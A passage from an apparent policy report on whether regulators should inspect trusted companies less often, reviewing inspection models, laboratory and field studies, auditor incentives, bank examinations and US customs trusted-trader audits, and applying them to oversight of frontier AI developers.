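| One clean inspection in five restores trust | 50% | 30% |
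| One clean inspection in ten restores trust | 0% | 50% |

Inspecting trusted companies more often moves more violators into the watched group, where they comply to regain trust. But it also makes trust less valuable. Once the chance of inspection for trusted companies passes about 0.35, regaining trust is no longer reason enough for watched companies to comply. All companies then end up in the watched group permanently, violating and paying the fines. A regulator that wants a high baseline inspection rate for trusted companies must therefore inspect watched companies more as well. If it inspected them two periods in three, they would comply no matter what trust was worth.

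A slower return to trust also raises compliance, because companies spend longer in the watched group, but if fewer than about 18% of clean inspections restored trust, watched companies would stop trying to regain it. Compliance stays at 17% for any fine from about 0.7 to just under 10, because watched companies already comply and trusted ones still find it cheaper to violate.

Friesen shows, however, that a regulator seeking full compliance gains nothing from having two groups. A company that always complies never enters the watched group, so the threat of being moved there adds no deterrence beyond the one-period rule. With a fine of 1.5, the regulator would have to inspect trusted companies two periods in three.

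This assumes that trusted status brings only fewer inspections and smaller fines. If it also brought faster approvals, trusted companies in the original example would comply if those approvals were worth at least 5.2 per period, about five times the cost of complying. If only one clean inspection in five restored trust, 1.8 would be enough. A valuable reward could keep trusted companies honest with few inspections, because they would have much more to lose. It would also give them more reason to lobby the officials who grant trusted status.

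### Responsive regulation

Harrington assumes that companies care only about money, whereas Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) assumes that their motives are mixed. Braithwaite had watched inspections of nursing homes, where the same manager could be caring in one conversation and hard-headed about profit in the next. Inspectors who threaten everyone lose the goodwill of managers who wanted to do the right thing, along with many useful tips, but companies that care only about profit will take advantage of inspectors who never punish anyone. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore recommend "tit for tat", in which inspectors cooperate first, punish a company that doesn't cooperate, and forgive it once it does.

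Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* arranges the regulator's options in an enforcement pyramid. Persuasion is at the bottom, where most cases should end. Above it are warning letters, civil fines, criminal prosecution, suspension of a license and, at the top, permanent loss of the license. A company has a reason to settle early because it knows the regulator can escalate.

The middle steps matter because regulators are reluctant to use drastic penalties. If a regulator's only power is to take a television station off the air, the station can ignore most of its complaints. US lawmakers have not yet given AI regulators many steps. New York will cap its fines at $3 million, and the July FRONTIER Act's emergency suspension would apply only to an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that quietly skipped half its safety tests would call for a response between these two.

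Ayres and Braithwaite drew partly on a study of 96 Australian regulators, which found that a group of agencies, including the central bank, had enormous powers but almost never used them. This fits the idea that regulators with strong powers can rely on persuasion, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that the data couldn't show whether these agencies got better results. An agency may also leave its powers unused because it is timid.

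The pyramid mostly concerns how a regulator responds to violations, not how hard it looks for them. A regulator could forgive first offenses and still inspect every developer equally often, so the case for patience does not justify fewer inspections. Ayres and Braithwaite do, however, favor less intrusive regulation for industries that perform well.

Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economies*, concedes that the sanctions at the top of the enforcement pyramid are expensive and require a capable state. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, describe a government department that struggled to adjust its inspections because it could not deploy its staff flexibly. Such a department could not move a company up and down the pyramid quickly enough for the company to notice.

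### Why repeated contact breeds capture

Tit for tat works only if the regulator and the company expect to meet again, because otherwise the company has no reason to return a favor. The Australian study found that agencies were more cooperative when they regulated few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors visited the same companies regularly, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry.

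Ayres and Braithwaite realized that these conditions also encourage regulatory capture and corruption. Two people who meet every month can gradually learn whether the other would bend a rule, and a corrupt bargain pays more if they can repeat it. An inspector can sell leniency only if companies would otherwise be punished. The Australian data, which Ayres and Braithwaite call highly speculative, suggested that corruption was most likely where agencies had close relationships with an industry and also punished it regularly.

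Frontier AI, with its handful of companies and small pool of experts, meets most of these conditions. Regulators usually guard against capture by rotating inspectors and limiting their discretion. But rotation would break up the relationships that make cooperation work, and an agency with few AI experts may have nobody to rotate in. Limiting discretion would prevent inspectors from accepting a better safety measure that isn't in the rules.

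Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is a third party, a public-interest group with three powers. It would see everything the regulator sees, take part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and have the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Companies could capture the group too, so other groups must be able to compete for its place. The group can have its own interest in the outcome. Ayres and Braithwaite suggest trade unions for workplace safety and even car rental firms for the quality of cars. In AI, the equivalent might be banks or hospitals that depend on the models they buy, though they would care more about reliability than about whether a model could help a stranger build a weapon. Giving outsiders full access would also increase the risk that dangerous test results or the models themselves leak.

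The review *Self-interest and responsive regulation* doubts that any of this would serve the public better, because Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence. For example, an environmental group that needs donations might prefer a dramatic lawsuit to quietly fixing the problem. Competition between groups would not remove that temptation and might strengthen it.

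The third party could also undermine Harrington's scheme, in which a regulator gains leverage by letting trusted violators off lightly. Heyes warns that if outsiders sue those violators, trusted status loses value and compliance could fall. The same conflict arises in Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory dealing* (1999), which explains lenient enforcement differently. In their account, an agency ignores violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose complying costs 15 in each of two areas and the largest fine is 10. A company would rather pay both fines, for a total of 20, than spend 30 to comply in both areas. But it will spend 15 to comply in one area if the agency overlooks the other. If an outsider sued over the second area, the company would lose its reason to comply in the first.

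A regulator could make such a deal with an AI developer by overlooking late paperwork in exchange for better protection against theft of its models. Outsiders would find it hard to distinguish this from regulatory capture, since in both cases the regulator knowingly lets violations pass. Publishing the terms would help outsiders see the difference, but every developer would also learn which violations the regulator was willing to overlook.

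### When users stop checking

*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies similar ideas to AI, but in its model users trust developers, which means checking their products less often. Developers choose between safe products, which cost them more, and unsafe ones, which expose them to a penalty. Some users never check, some check every time, and some check until they have seen three safe rounds in a row and then check only one time in four. Others stop using a product after three unsafe rounds and only occasionally look again. Some never use AI. Over time, users and developers copy whatever has worked well for others like them.

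In the model's three simple long-run outcomes, developers build unsafe products that nobody uses, unsafe products that many people use, or safe products that many people use. The third outcome is stable if the penalty exceeds the extra cost of safety. This is the same as the one-period rule, with the penalty representing the chance of inspection times the fine.

When the penalty is too small, the outcome depends heavily on the cost of checking. In one set of simulations, safety cost 0.5 and the penalty was only 0.1. When the cost of checking was low, users stayed alert and developers built safe products. When each check cost 0.5, behavior cycled: users became less vigilant once products were safe, developers then cut back on safety, and users became vigilant again. When each check cost 1, users stopped checking, developers built unsafe products, and most users eventually abandoned them.

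Those cycles are a simple model of complacency, in which users stop checking because checks that keep finding nothing are no longer worth the cost, not because anyone gets bored or careless. A second set of simulations, with learners who experimented, suggests a partial remedy. Safe development survived higher checking costs as long as some users kept checking occasionally. When learners experimented more, 56% of developers were safe even when each check cost 2. A regulator could deliberately do what these users did by continuing to make some random checks of every developer.

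The study can't show directly what would happen if a regulator trusted developers, because it models the regulator as a fixed penalty that doesn't depend on a developer's record. Combined with Harrington's model, it suggests that fewer inspections would lower the expected penalty for trusted developers, perhaps below the cost of safety. Pressure from users would then have to supply the rest of the incentive, and users might not want to apply it. The outcome in which unsafe products are popular is stable if the penalty is too small and the products still benefit their users. Users also have little reason to look for dangers that mainly threaten other people. A programmer, for example, may be delighted with a coding assistant whose developer never tested whether it could help someone make a pathogen.

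### Which assumptions fail for AI

Harrington's model suits a regulator with thousands of small polluters and few inspectors. With six frontier developers, the original scheme would need one inspection per period on average and leave five developers in violation. Giving each developer a two-in-three chance of inspection would need four inspections per period and leave none in violation. Three fewer inspections per period is a small benefit for that much noncompliance, even if each inspection occupies a team of specialists for weeks.

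A small industry also makes severe threats harder to carry out. Cason and Gangadharan describe an extension of the model that adds a third group, for repeat offenders, which no company can ever leave. The threat of being placed in this group can greatly reduce violations. But if inspectors sometimes fail a company that is complying, every company eventually ends up in it. In an industry of six developers, a few such mistakes would end the distinction between trusted and watched ones.

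The model also assumes that inspections never miss a violation. If inspectors missed more than about three in ten violations in the original example, violators would regain trust by luck so often that watched companies would stop complying. Companies can also make violations harder to find. Heyes describes how a polluter might build clean sections of a plant to lower the odds that an inspector samples a dirty one. In that analysis, more frequent inspections encourage such tricks, while more thorough ones discourage them. An AI developer could similarly keep one team's records in order for inspectors. A regulator that trusts a developer would therefore do better to inspect it less often than to inspect it less thoroughly.

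Fast change weakens the scheme further, because a developer's costs can rise suddenly. Suppose a developer has complied for years at a cost of 0.1 per period, and then a rival's new model makes every week of testing more expensive and raises the cost to 0.5. The developer will violate while trusted, and the regulator will need ten periods on average to notice. If a period is three months, that is two and a half years, long enough for several new models. The regulator's leverage also depends on how much the developer cares about the future. In the example, that leverage disappears if the developer's discount factor falls below about 0.48, which could happen if the developer believed that the next few months would decide which company dominated the industry.

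Fines for AI developers are small compared with what safety may cost them. However a regulator arranges its groups, a company can always violate forever and pay every fine. With a discount factor of 0.9, all those fines together cost at most ten times a single fine. If New York treated a year's neglect as one violation and charged its $3 million maximum each time, fines could never make it worthwhile for a developer to spend more than $30 million a year on compliance. Developers have other reasons to be careful, such as their reputation and their staff's convictions, but those don't depend on the inspection scheme.

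A larger fine would help only up to the company's total wealth. A catastrophe could cost far more than that, and no fine could undo the deaths. In Harrington's model, the regulator aims for a certain average rate of compliance, so one company's good conduct makes up for another's violation. This is reasonable for late reports or small spills. Friesen suggests that regulators of toxic substances should aim for nearly full compliance, where dividing companies into groups has little or no advantage. The same reasoning applies to safeguards against helping someone build a biological weapon, so a regulator should check these equally often at every frontier developer. It could still use past records to decide how often to audit routine paperwork.

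## Experiments and natural experiments on inspection

Harrington's model predicts that trusted companies will break the rules and that watched companies will comply to win back trust. Regulators' data are a poor test of this, because nobody knows what the uninspected companies did. Economists have therefore tested the model in laboratories, where they can see every choice.

### Students playing polluters

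Cason and Gangadharan paid 114 undergraduates at Purdue University to decide in each period whether to comply with a rule or violate it. Complying cost a fixed amount. Students in the trusted group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the watched group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. Students moved between the groups as companies do in Harrington's model, and a clean inspection returned a student to the trusted group with a probability of 90% in some rounds and 10% in others. After each period, the round had a 90% chance of continuing, which gave students a reason to care about the future.

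Trusted students cheated much as the model predicts. In the six main versions of the game it says they should always violate, and they did so between 73% and 93% of the time. Watched students were harder to predict:

| Cost of complying | Chance that a clean inspection restores trust | Predicted compliance while watched | Observed compliance while watched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 82% |
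| 100 | 10% | 100% | 78% |
| 200 | 90% | 100% | 63% |
| 200 | 10% | 0% | 51% |
| 375 | 90% | 0% | 36% |
| 375 | 10% | 0% | 19% |

The two middle rows are the best test of leverage because complying costs 200, more than the expected fine of 150, so only the hope of regaining trust makes it worthwhile. A good chance of regaining trust raised compliance by 12 percentage points, compared with the predicted 100.

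Under the theory, compliance should also collapse if trust is too hard to regain, because watched companies will give up. That didn't happen here. Counting both groups at a cost of 200, students complied about 30% of the time when trust was easy to regain and 42% when it was hard, because they then spent three quarters of their time being watched. Making trust harder to regain required roughly a third more inspections. A regulator that can afford the extra inspections may therefore be able to make companies wait longer for trust than the theory suggests.

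Cason and Gangadharan explain the gap between prediction and behavior with a model in which people usually choose the more profitable option but sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake loses them little money. Using a single number for how error-prone the students were, the model came within 14 percentage points of every observed violation rate. This is a problem for the version of Harrington's scheme that needs the fewest inspections, because it gives watched companies only just enough reason to comply. With almost nothing to lose from a mistake, error-prone companies would comply only about half the time.

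The experiment also found no naturally honest students. Every participant violated at least a third of the time and complied at least 15% of the time, depending on the incentives. Being in the trusted group mostly meant that a student had not been caught recently. Companies may differ from each other more than students do, since they have lawyers, reputations and staff with moral convictions, and they have more at stake than the $12.75 that the median student earned.

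Clark, Friesen and Muller (2004), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Regulator*, had earlier compared Harrington's scheme and Friesen's with purely random inspection. They found a trade-off between more compliance and fewer inspections. Friesen's scheme needed slightly fewer inspections, while Harrington's did well on compliance per inspection. Under Harrington's scheme, participants complied 12% of the time while trusted and 75% while watched. Clark and colleagues labeled the choices "Option A" and "Option B", while Cason and Gangadharan called them "comply" and "violate". Cason and Gangadharan observed 11% and 63% compliance in the most similar version of their game, so the moral language apparently did little to increase compliance.

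An older tax experiment suggests a better design for some rules. Alm, Cronshaw and McKee (1993), whose results Cason and Gangadharan summarize, compared two responses to catching a cheat. When the auditor promised to check the next two years, people cheated until they were caught and then complied until the extra checks ended. Compliance was higher when the auditor went back through earlier years, because people could no longer limit their losses by complying after they were caught. A pollution inspector usually can't check earlier years because the emissions are gone. But a regulator could require AI developers to keep their test results and records of who approved each release, and could examine several years of them after finding one serious lapse. A trusted developer would know that the regulator might still inspect any period it had skipped.

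Lighter oversight is also a reward, and experimenters have studied rewards less than fines. Henderson tested both online in *Auditing with Rewards for Honesty and Punishments for Cheating*. A small chance of a large reward reduced cheating when combined with punishment, but small rewards had no effect or increased cheating. If companies respond similarly, sparing a developer one routine audit a year would be a weak incentive, but faster approval of new models might be a strong one.

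Evidence from real polluters is more limited but points the same way. According to Cason and Gangadharan, Helland (1998) found that US pulp and paper mills caught in violation faced more frequent inspections for the next three to six months. Eckert (2004) found that inspecting Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

### Does an inspection make anyone safer?

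In these games, an inspection can only catch a violation. A real inspector may also notice a hazard that the company had missed, so reducing inspections could do harm even at a company that doesn't want to cheat. Workplace safety offers the best evidence because regulators have used lotteries to choose some of the workplaces they inspect.

Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) studied 409 California workplaces that the state's safety agency had picked at random for inspection from dangerous industries, in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*. They paired each one with a similar workplace that the agency had not inspected. Injuries fell 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell 26%. The margins of error were wide, and the true drop in injuries could have been as small as 2%. Levine and colleagues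 found no sign that inspections hurt employment, sales, credit ratings or company survival.

Employers must keep a log of injuries, and inspectors often find the log incomplete and order the employer to improve it. Recorded injuries can then rise while the workplace gets safer. Levine (2012) told a congressional subcommittee that injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal government fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The California study avoided this problem by using workers' compensation claims, since inspections give employers no new reason to report those. Researchers comparing trusted and ordinary AI developers would need a similar source of data, such as reports from customers or outside security researchers, because a closely inspected developer will probably log its own incidents more thoroughly.

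The California study was not quite a randomized trial. Levine and colleagues knew which firms the agency had drawn but not the full list it drew from, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms to visit. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor rated the study's causal evidence as moderate when it reviewed the study, though it noted that injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections. The sample covered only single-site firms with at least ten employees.

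*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) is a larger study of inspections that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) assigned at random. Each year OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates. When a local office couldn't inspect every workplace on its list, software chose a random subset. The study compares workplaces chosen between 2001 and 2010 with those passed over, and estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction.

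That figure is less certain than it looks. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, Arnold Ventures, which funded the research, reports that being chosen for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3% over four years. That result came from the analysis the researchers had committed to in advance, and it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The estimate grew later partly because the researchers extended the period and adjusted for workplaces whose inspections didn't follow the lottery. In the appendix to their paper, Johnson and colleagues show that four years after the lottery, OSHA had inspected 78% of the chosen workplaces but also 28% of the others, which made the two groups more alike. The adjustment is reasonable, but it leaves more room for judgment than a simple comparison.

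Even so, the inspections seem well worth their cost. Johnson and colleagues put the cost to society of one serious injury at about $54,000. Preventing 2.4 of them would save around $128,000, and an inspection cost OSHA about $3,400, although employers also had to pay for any repairs. If visits to AI developers were nearly as productive, a regulator would need to save a lot of staff time to justify giving them up. They might be less productive at first, because few AI examiners have visited more than a handful of labs, while an OSHA inspector has seen hundreds of factories and can recognize a missing machine guard.

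Studies disagree about how long the benefit of an inspection lasts, which would help a regulator decide how long a trusted company can go between visits. In California, the decline in injuries persisted for at least five years. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* (Li and Singleton, 2019) compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's inspection list. It found fewer injuries serious enough to cause time off, restricted work or a transfer, but only in the calendar year after the inspection, and the effect was clearest in manufacturing. If a factory's improvements can fade within a year or two, an AI developer that retrains its models and reorganizes its teams every few months could lose its own sooner.

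### Did the threat of inspection matter?

Harrington's scheme relies on companies changing their behavior because they fear inspection. Johnson and colleagues tested this with the same cutoffs. A workplace just above the cutoff was about 31 percentage points more likely to be inspected that year or the next than one just below it. Among workplaces that OSHA hadn't inspected, those above the cutoff had no fewer injuries the following year than those below it, so the higher risk of inspection had apparently made no difference.

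This doesn't refute Harrington, because OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived. The cutoffs also changed from year to year and depended on injury rates from two years before, so managers would have struggled to work out their risk of inspection. That may be why Johnson and colleagues found no sign of employers underreporting injuries to stay just below the cutoff.

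An AI developer with trusted status would know its status, so the threat of losing it might influence the developer more than OSHA's secret list influenced factories. The developer might also be more tempted than those factories to hide incidents that would count against it. A regulator could reduce that temptation by not publishing a fixed number of incidents at which a developer loses its status. But the regulator would then have to rely more on discretion, and developers would find it harder to know what earns trust.

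### Choosing whom to inspect

Moving inspections from trusted companies to others helps only if the regulator knows where inspections will do the most good. Each year, OSHA and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee, so they have strong reasons to choose those workplaces well.

Johnson and colleagues used machine learning to estimate how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by inspecting different workplaces. They trained their models on half of the workplaces in the lottery, using past injuries, size, industry, earlier inspections and other data, and tested the predictions on the other half. With the same number of inspections, OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by visiting the workplaces where an inspection was likely to prevent the most. Visiting those likely to have the most injuries would have worked nearly as well. In *Making Workplaces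 Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024), the same researchers estimate that better targeting could have meant up to 16,000 fewer injured workers over the decade.

Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes a study's finding that OSHA could have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries just by inspecting the workplaces with the most past injuries. This simple use of past records would have captured most of the gain from better targeting. OSHA had instead used injury *rates* from a single earlier year. A rate can jump because of two accidents at a small workshop, while a large warehouse with a lower rate may injure far more people. The researchers also conclude that a bad record doesn't guarantee that a workplace is dangerous today.

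Any inspection system based on past injuries also misses some dangerous firms. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) explains that targeting by injury rate sends inspectors to many fully compliant firms while missing those that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. The article suggests looking at other warning signs, such as financial trouble or violations of unrelated rules. For an AI developer, these might include a rushed release schedule, departures of safety staff or late routine reports. Nobody has yet tested whether any of these predicts dangerous conduct by a developer, so a regulator could use them to decide where to look first but not whom to punish.

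### More inspections in Gujarat

A trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether officials can pick out bad performers without an algorithm. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator on a sample of 960 industrial plants. For a randomly chosen group, the regulator doubled the inspection rate and assigned the extra visits at random instead of letting officials choose.

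The additional visits increased compliance only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the ones officials chose. Using a model fitted to the trial, Duflo and colleagues estimate that half of the plants got less than one inspection a year, while those that officials expected to be the dirtiest might get ten. They also estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

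The study of pollution inspections by Duflo and colleagues is the best field evidence for concentrating checks on poor performers. It is also relevant to regulatory capture, because officials could have used their discretion to protect friends or collect bribes. Any such abuse did not outweigh the benefit of their local knowledge. But the officials still had poor information, and the researchers found that better monitoring would have cut pollution further.

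The weak effect of random visits in Gujarat can be reconciled with the American results, because the American inspections were random only within high-risk groups, which is already a form of targeting. OSHA held its lottery among workplaces with injury rates several times the national average, and California drew from dangerous industries. All frontier developers would belong to a high-risk group, so random inspections of them might work more like OSHA's than Gujarat's.

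Random checks can also reveal that a plant nobody suspected has become worse, a benefit that these comparisons leave out. Officials would miss this if they visited only the plants they already suspect. Frontier developers are few enough that a regulator could check all of them and use what it knows to decide which need a second visit.

### The value of escalating

*Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) examines what happens when a regulator gets tougher with repeat offenders. Under the US Clean Air Act, plants with serious or repeated violations can become "high priority violators", which brings closer scrutiny and higher fines. The researchers built a model of how a plant decides when to invest in cleaner equipment and fitted it to data on how American plants and regulators behaved. When they simulated regulators who ignored a plant's history, the damage from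 pollution was 164% higher for the same total in fines.

This result supports Harrington's basic idea with data on real companies. But it comes from a simulation, so it depends on the model correctly predicting how plants would react to a system they never faced. It also estimates the value of treating bad performers harshly, which a regulator can do without going easy on good ones. For example, it can inspect every developer twice a year and visit one with serious lapses every month. The July FRONTIER Act would work roughly this way.

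### Who picks and pays the auditor

Many proposals for AI oversight would let developers choose and pay the private bodies that check them. The state of Gujarat once had a similar system for pollution, which required many industrial plants to get an annual environmental audit from an auditor they hired and paid.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested an alternative auditing system at 473 plants over two years. About half the plants stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. They sent other people to repeat some measurements, and in the second year they paid auditors more for accuracy.

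Under the old system, auditors tended to report pollution just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. Plants under the new system then reduced their pollution, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the incentives mattered more than who the auditors were.

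This should worry anyone designing a market for IVOs. The FRONTIER Act's ban on fees that depend on the result would not have solved the problem in Gujarat, because auditors there could please their clients without such a fee. ARI's final phase, in which the government assigns one of each developer's two IVOs, is closer to what worked there.

Because the trial changed several things at once, a legislator can't learn from it which one mattered most. Random assignment might achieve little if developers still paid their auditors directly, and central payment might achieve little if nobody ever repeated the auditors' work. The safest course is to copy all the changes. That would be harder in AI, where there may be only a few competent IVOs to choose from, and each will hope to get other work from the same few developers, perhaps as a consultant.

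Checking an auditor's accuracy would also be harder. A second technician can measure the same chimney and compare the readings, but two competent IVOs could honestly disagree about whether a developer's safeguards are good enough against a risk that has never materialized. A regulator could still repeat the parts of an audit that have clear answers, such as whether the developer ran the tests it described or whether a known method of bypassing a safeguard still works. But paying IVOs for accuracy on those questions might lead them to neglect the harder ones.

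Trusted status would make the problem worse if it depended on these reports. A plant in Gujarat wanted a passing report to avoid trouble with the regulator. A developer would have the same reason to look for a lenient IVO, and a second reason if good reports also brought fewer inspections. Government examiners would then visit less often and have fewer chances to catch inaccurate reports.

### Banks that earn a longer gap

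American banking has the closest existing arrangement to earned lighter oversight of a whole company. Federal law normally requires supervisors to examine a bank on site every 12 months. A bank can go 18 months between examinations if it has good supervisory ratings, enough capital and total assets below a set limit. The rule therefore combines a judgment about the bank's condition with a limit on how much damage it could do.

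In *The Effects of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Rezende and Wu (2014) compared banks just above and just below the size limits that determine how often supervisors must examine them. These banks otherwise differ little. They found that more frequent examinations made banks more profitable, mainly by reducing loan losses and late repayments. Supervisors seem to have stopped banks from taking some risks that would have lost the banks money.

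This is evidence against the claim that lighter oversight does no harm when a company deserves it. Only banks in good condition could qualify for the longer gap, so the size limits mainly affected banks that supervisors already trusted. These banks still benefited from the extra visits. Outside examiners may have been better at spotting loans that confident managers had misjudged, even if the banks weren't hiding anything. Complacency could produce the same pattern, but Rezende and Wu's comparison can't separate it from ordinary error.

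The difference between 12 and 18 months is modest, and supervisors can still monitor a bank between visits because banks file detailed financial reports every quarter. Frontier developers don't file reports that are as standardized. An AI company would also change far more in 18 months than a small-town bank would. It might release several generations of models, while most of the bank's loans would still be to the same kinds of borrower.

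In 2018, Congress made many more banks eligible for a longer gap between examinations by raising the size limit from $1 billion to $3 billion in assets. Researchers could follow the newly eligible banks and compare them with banks still above the limit, but the pandemic came within two years, and government support for households and businesses kept many borrowers from defaulting. A lack of loan losses in those years is therefore weak evidence that the longer gap was harmless. Researchers studying AI would face the same difficulty if a regulator relaxed its checks just as the technology or the market changed.

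### Where the results agree, and where they stop

Inspection usually improved behavior or safety, even among companies that regulators had little reason to suspect. Extra checks did more good when officials directed them at poor performers, provided the officials had useful information. Private auditors were much more honest when the companies they checked didn't control their jobs and pay. These results support adding checks at bad performers more strongly than removing them at good ones. Trusted participants in laboratory experiments mostly cheated, and well-rated banks did worse when they were examined less often.

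All of these studies depend on frequent, measurable failures. In the OSHA lottery, workplaces that weren't chosen for inspection averaged more than four serious injuries a year. Even with thousands of workplaces, the planned analysis fell just short of statistical significance.

Catastrophes caused by AI are likely to be much rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three developers each run a 1% risk of catastrophe a year, while three others get more inspections and each run half that risk. To have a good chance of telling the two groups apart, researchers would need more than a thousand years of data, during which dozens of catastrophes would be expected.

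A regulator could instead run experiments on smaller failures that might lead to a catastrophe, such as skipped tests, weak access controls or unreported incidents. With so few developers, randomizing within companies would make more sense than randomizing between them. Examiners might select twenty of a developer's fifty safety procedures at random for a thorough check, then come back six months later and inspect all fifty. If the twenty had improved much more than the rest, the developer evidently needed the checks. If all fifty were in good order both times, the regulator would have a reason to check those procedures less often, but it still wouldn't know whether they could prevent the disaster they were designed for.

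## Audits of customs trusted-trader programs

For more than twenty years, customs agencies have inspected trusted companies less often than others. The best-documented program is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT), which US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started in November 2001. Officials worried that terrorists might hide a weapon in a shipping container, but they couldn't open every container without stopping trade. CBP therefore offered companies fewer inspections if they secured their own supply chains.

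The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly reviewed CTPAT. According to GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2026), the program had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, including importers, trucking firms, shipping lines, airlines and customs brokers. Their cargo made up just over half of US imports by value. CBP ran the program with 157 staff and $40.5 million a year.

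### How a company earns trusted status

GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2008) describes five steps:

1. The company applies online and agrees to take part.
2. Within 60 days, it submits a security profile explaining how it meets CBP's minimum criteria for its type of business. An importer, for example, needs written procedures for sealing containers.
3. CBP compares the profile with the criteria, usually within 90 days, and looks for gaps.
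4. CBP vets the company by checking its history of customs violations. If CBP is satisfied, the company becomes a certified member and starts to receive benefits.
5. Within about a year, CBP specialists visit the company, and sometimes its foreign suppliers, to validate that the security measures in the profile exist. A visit lasts between 4 and 12 hours.

Until U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) first visits a member, the member's trusted status is based on a clean customs record and a written promise. CBP must then repeat the visit at least every four years.

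The main benefit for importers is a lower risk score. CBP's software scores every arriving shipment, and officers use the scores to decide what to examine. Certification lowers an importer's score a little, validation lowers it more, and security beyond the minimum lowers it further. GAO's *Supply Chain Security* (2017) lists other benefits. Validated trucking firms can use the Free and Secure Trade (FAST) lanes at many Canadian and Mexican border crossings, and members' shipments go to the front of the line for examination. CBP can still inspect any shipment, and it can suspend or remove a member whose security falls short.

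### Benefits before verification

At first, CBP gave companies benefits as soon as they applied, before anyone had read their security profiles. GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005) reports that in February 2004 CBP began withholding benefits until it had reviewed a company's paperwork. But CBP also said it would help a company improve a weak profile rather than reject the company.

CBP had planned to visit every member within three years of certifying it, but the program grew too fast. Membership rose from about 1,700 in January 2003 to more than 7,300 in November 2004, when CBP had only about 40 specialists. By then it had validated 409 companies, or about 10% of those it had certified. There are too few frontier developers to overwhelm a regulator this way, but their frequent new models could.

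The visits were also undemanding. CBP and the company agreed in advance on which security measures the specialists would examine and which sites they would visit. CBP had no minimum standard for a validation, and it discouraged specialists from using a set checklist because it didn't want to appear to be conducting an audit. In one case, specialists visited facilities in Central America to validate a major retailer that imported the vast majority of its goods from Asia.

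Companies helped to choose how U.S. Customs and Border Protection would check them, which could have led to regulatory capture. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by letting a developer decide which of its safety teams the examiners interview. The developer knows its own systems best, so its advice would be useful, but the examiners should choose.

### More visits, but few usable results

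CBP improved a good deal over the next three years. By the end of 2007 it had about four times as many specialists and had validated 79% of certified members. It had also written stricter security criteria and begun giving importers the larger benefits only after a visit. Other types of company, about half of the members, still received all their benefits before any visit.

CBP gave its specialists an electronic questionnaire so that they would all collect the same information. The longest of its three versions had more than 900 lines, and every answer was "no" unless the specialist changed it. A "no" could mean that a warehouse lacked a fence, that the question didn't apply or that the specialist had skipped it, so CBP could not use the answers to find out which security measures members lacked. GAO reports that CBP later removed the default answer.

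Specialists asked questions, read policies and looked around, but didn't test whether the security measures worked. CBP considered such testing impractical. Some members had paid for audits of their own security, but the 11 specialists GAO interviewed weren't using the results. GAO read three letters that CBP had chosen as typical of those it sent to members after a visit. In two of them, CBP told a company that it qualified for greater benefits, but also listed security problems the company still had to fix. CBP had no systematic way of checking whether companies fixed such problems.

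CBP reported that 98% of members complied with its security guidelines in 2007. That October it began measuring compliance partly by how few validations ended in a member's suspension or removal. A regulator should avoid this kind of measure, because the figures would improve if the specialists who conduct validations became more lenient. CBP had no measure of whether members' supply chains had become more secure.

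It is also unclear how much the prospect of fewer inspections motivated companies. In a 2007 survey that CBP commissioned from the University of Virginia, nearly a third of respondents thought the benefits of CTPAT outweighed the costs, and nearly a quarter thought they were about equal. More than half of the non-importers who responded said they had joined because their business partners required it. Only 29% of members responded, so these figures may not represent the rest. But they suggest that large customers, such as banks and hospitals, might do as much as a regulator to get AI developers to seek certification.

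CBP had much less success with private validators. China didn't allow CBP's specialists to visit, so in 2007 CBP let importers that bought mostly from China hire one of 11 approved contractors instead. An importer that passed could qualify for greater benefits. Of 304 eligible companies, 14 expressed interest, and by December only one had gone through a validation. Companies disliked the cost and didn't want to share business secrets with a contractor. AI developers would have similar worries about showing an IVO their unreleased models, so a voluntary scheme might attract few of them even if it offered lighter oversight.

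### How much lighter were the inspections?

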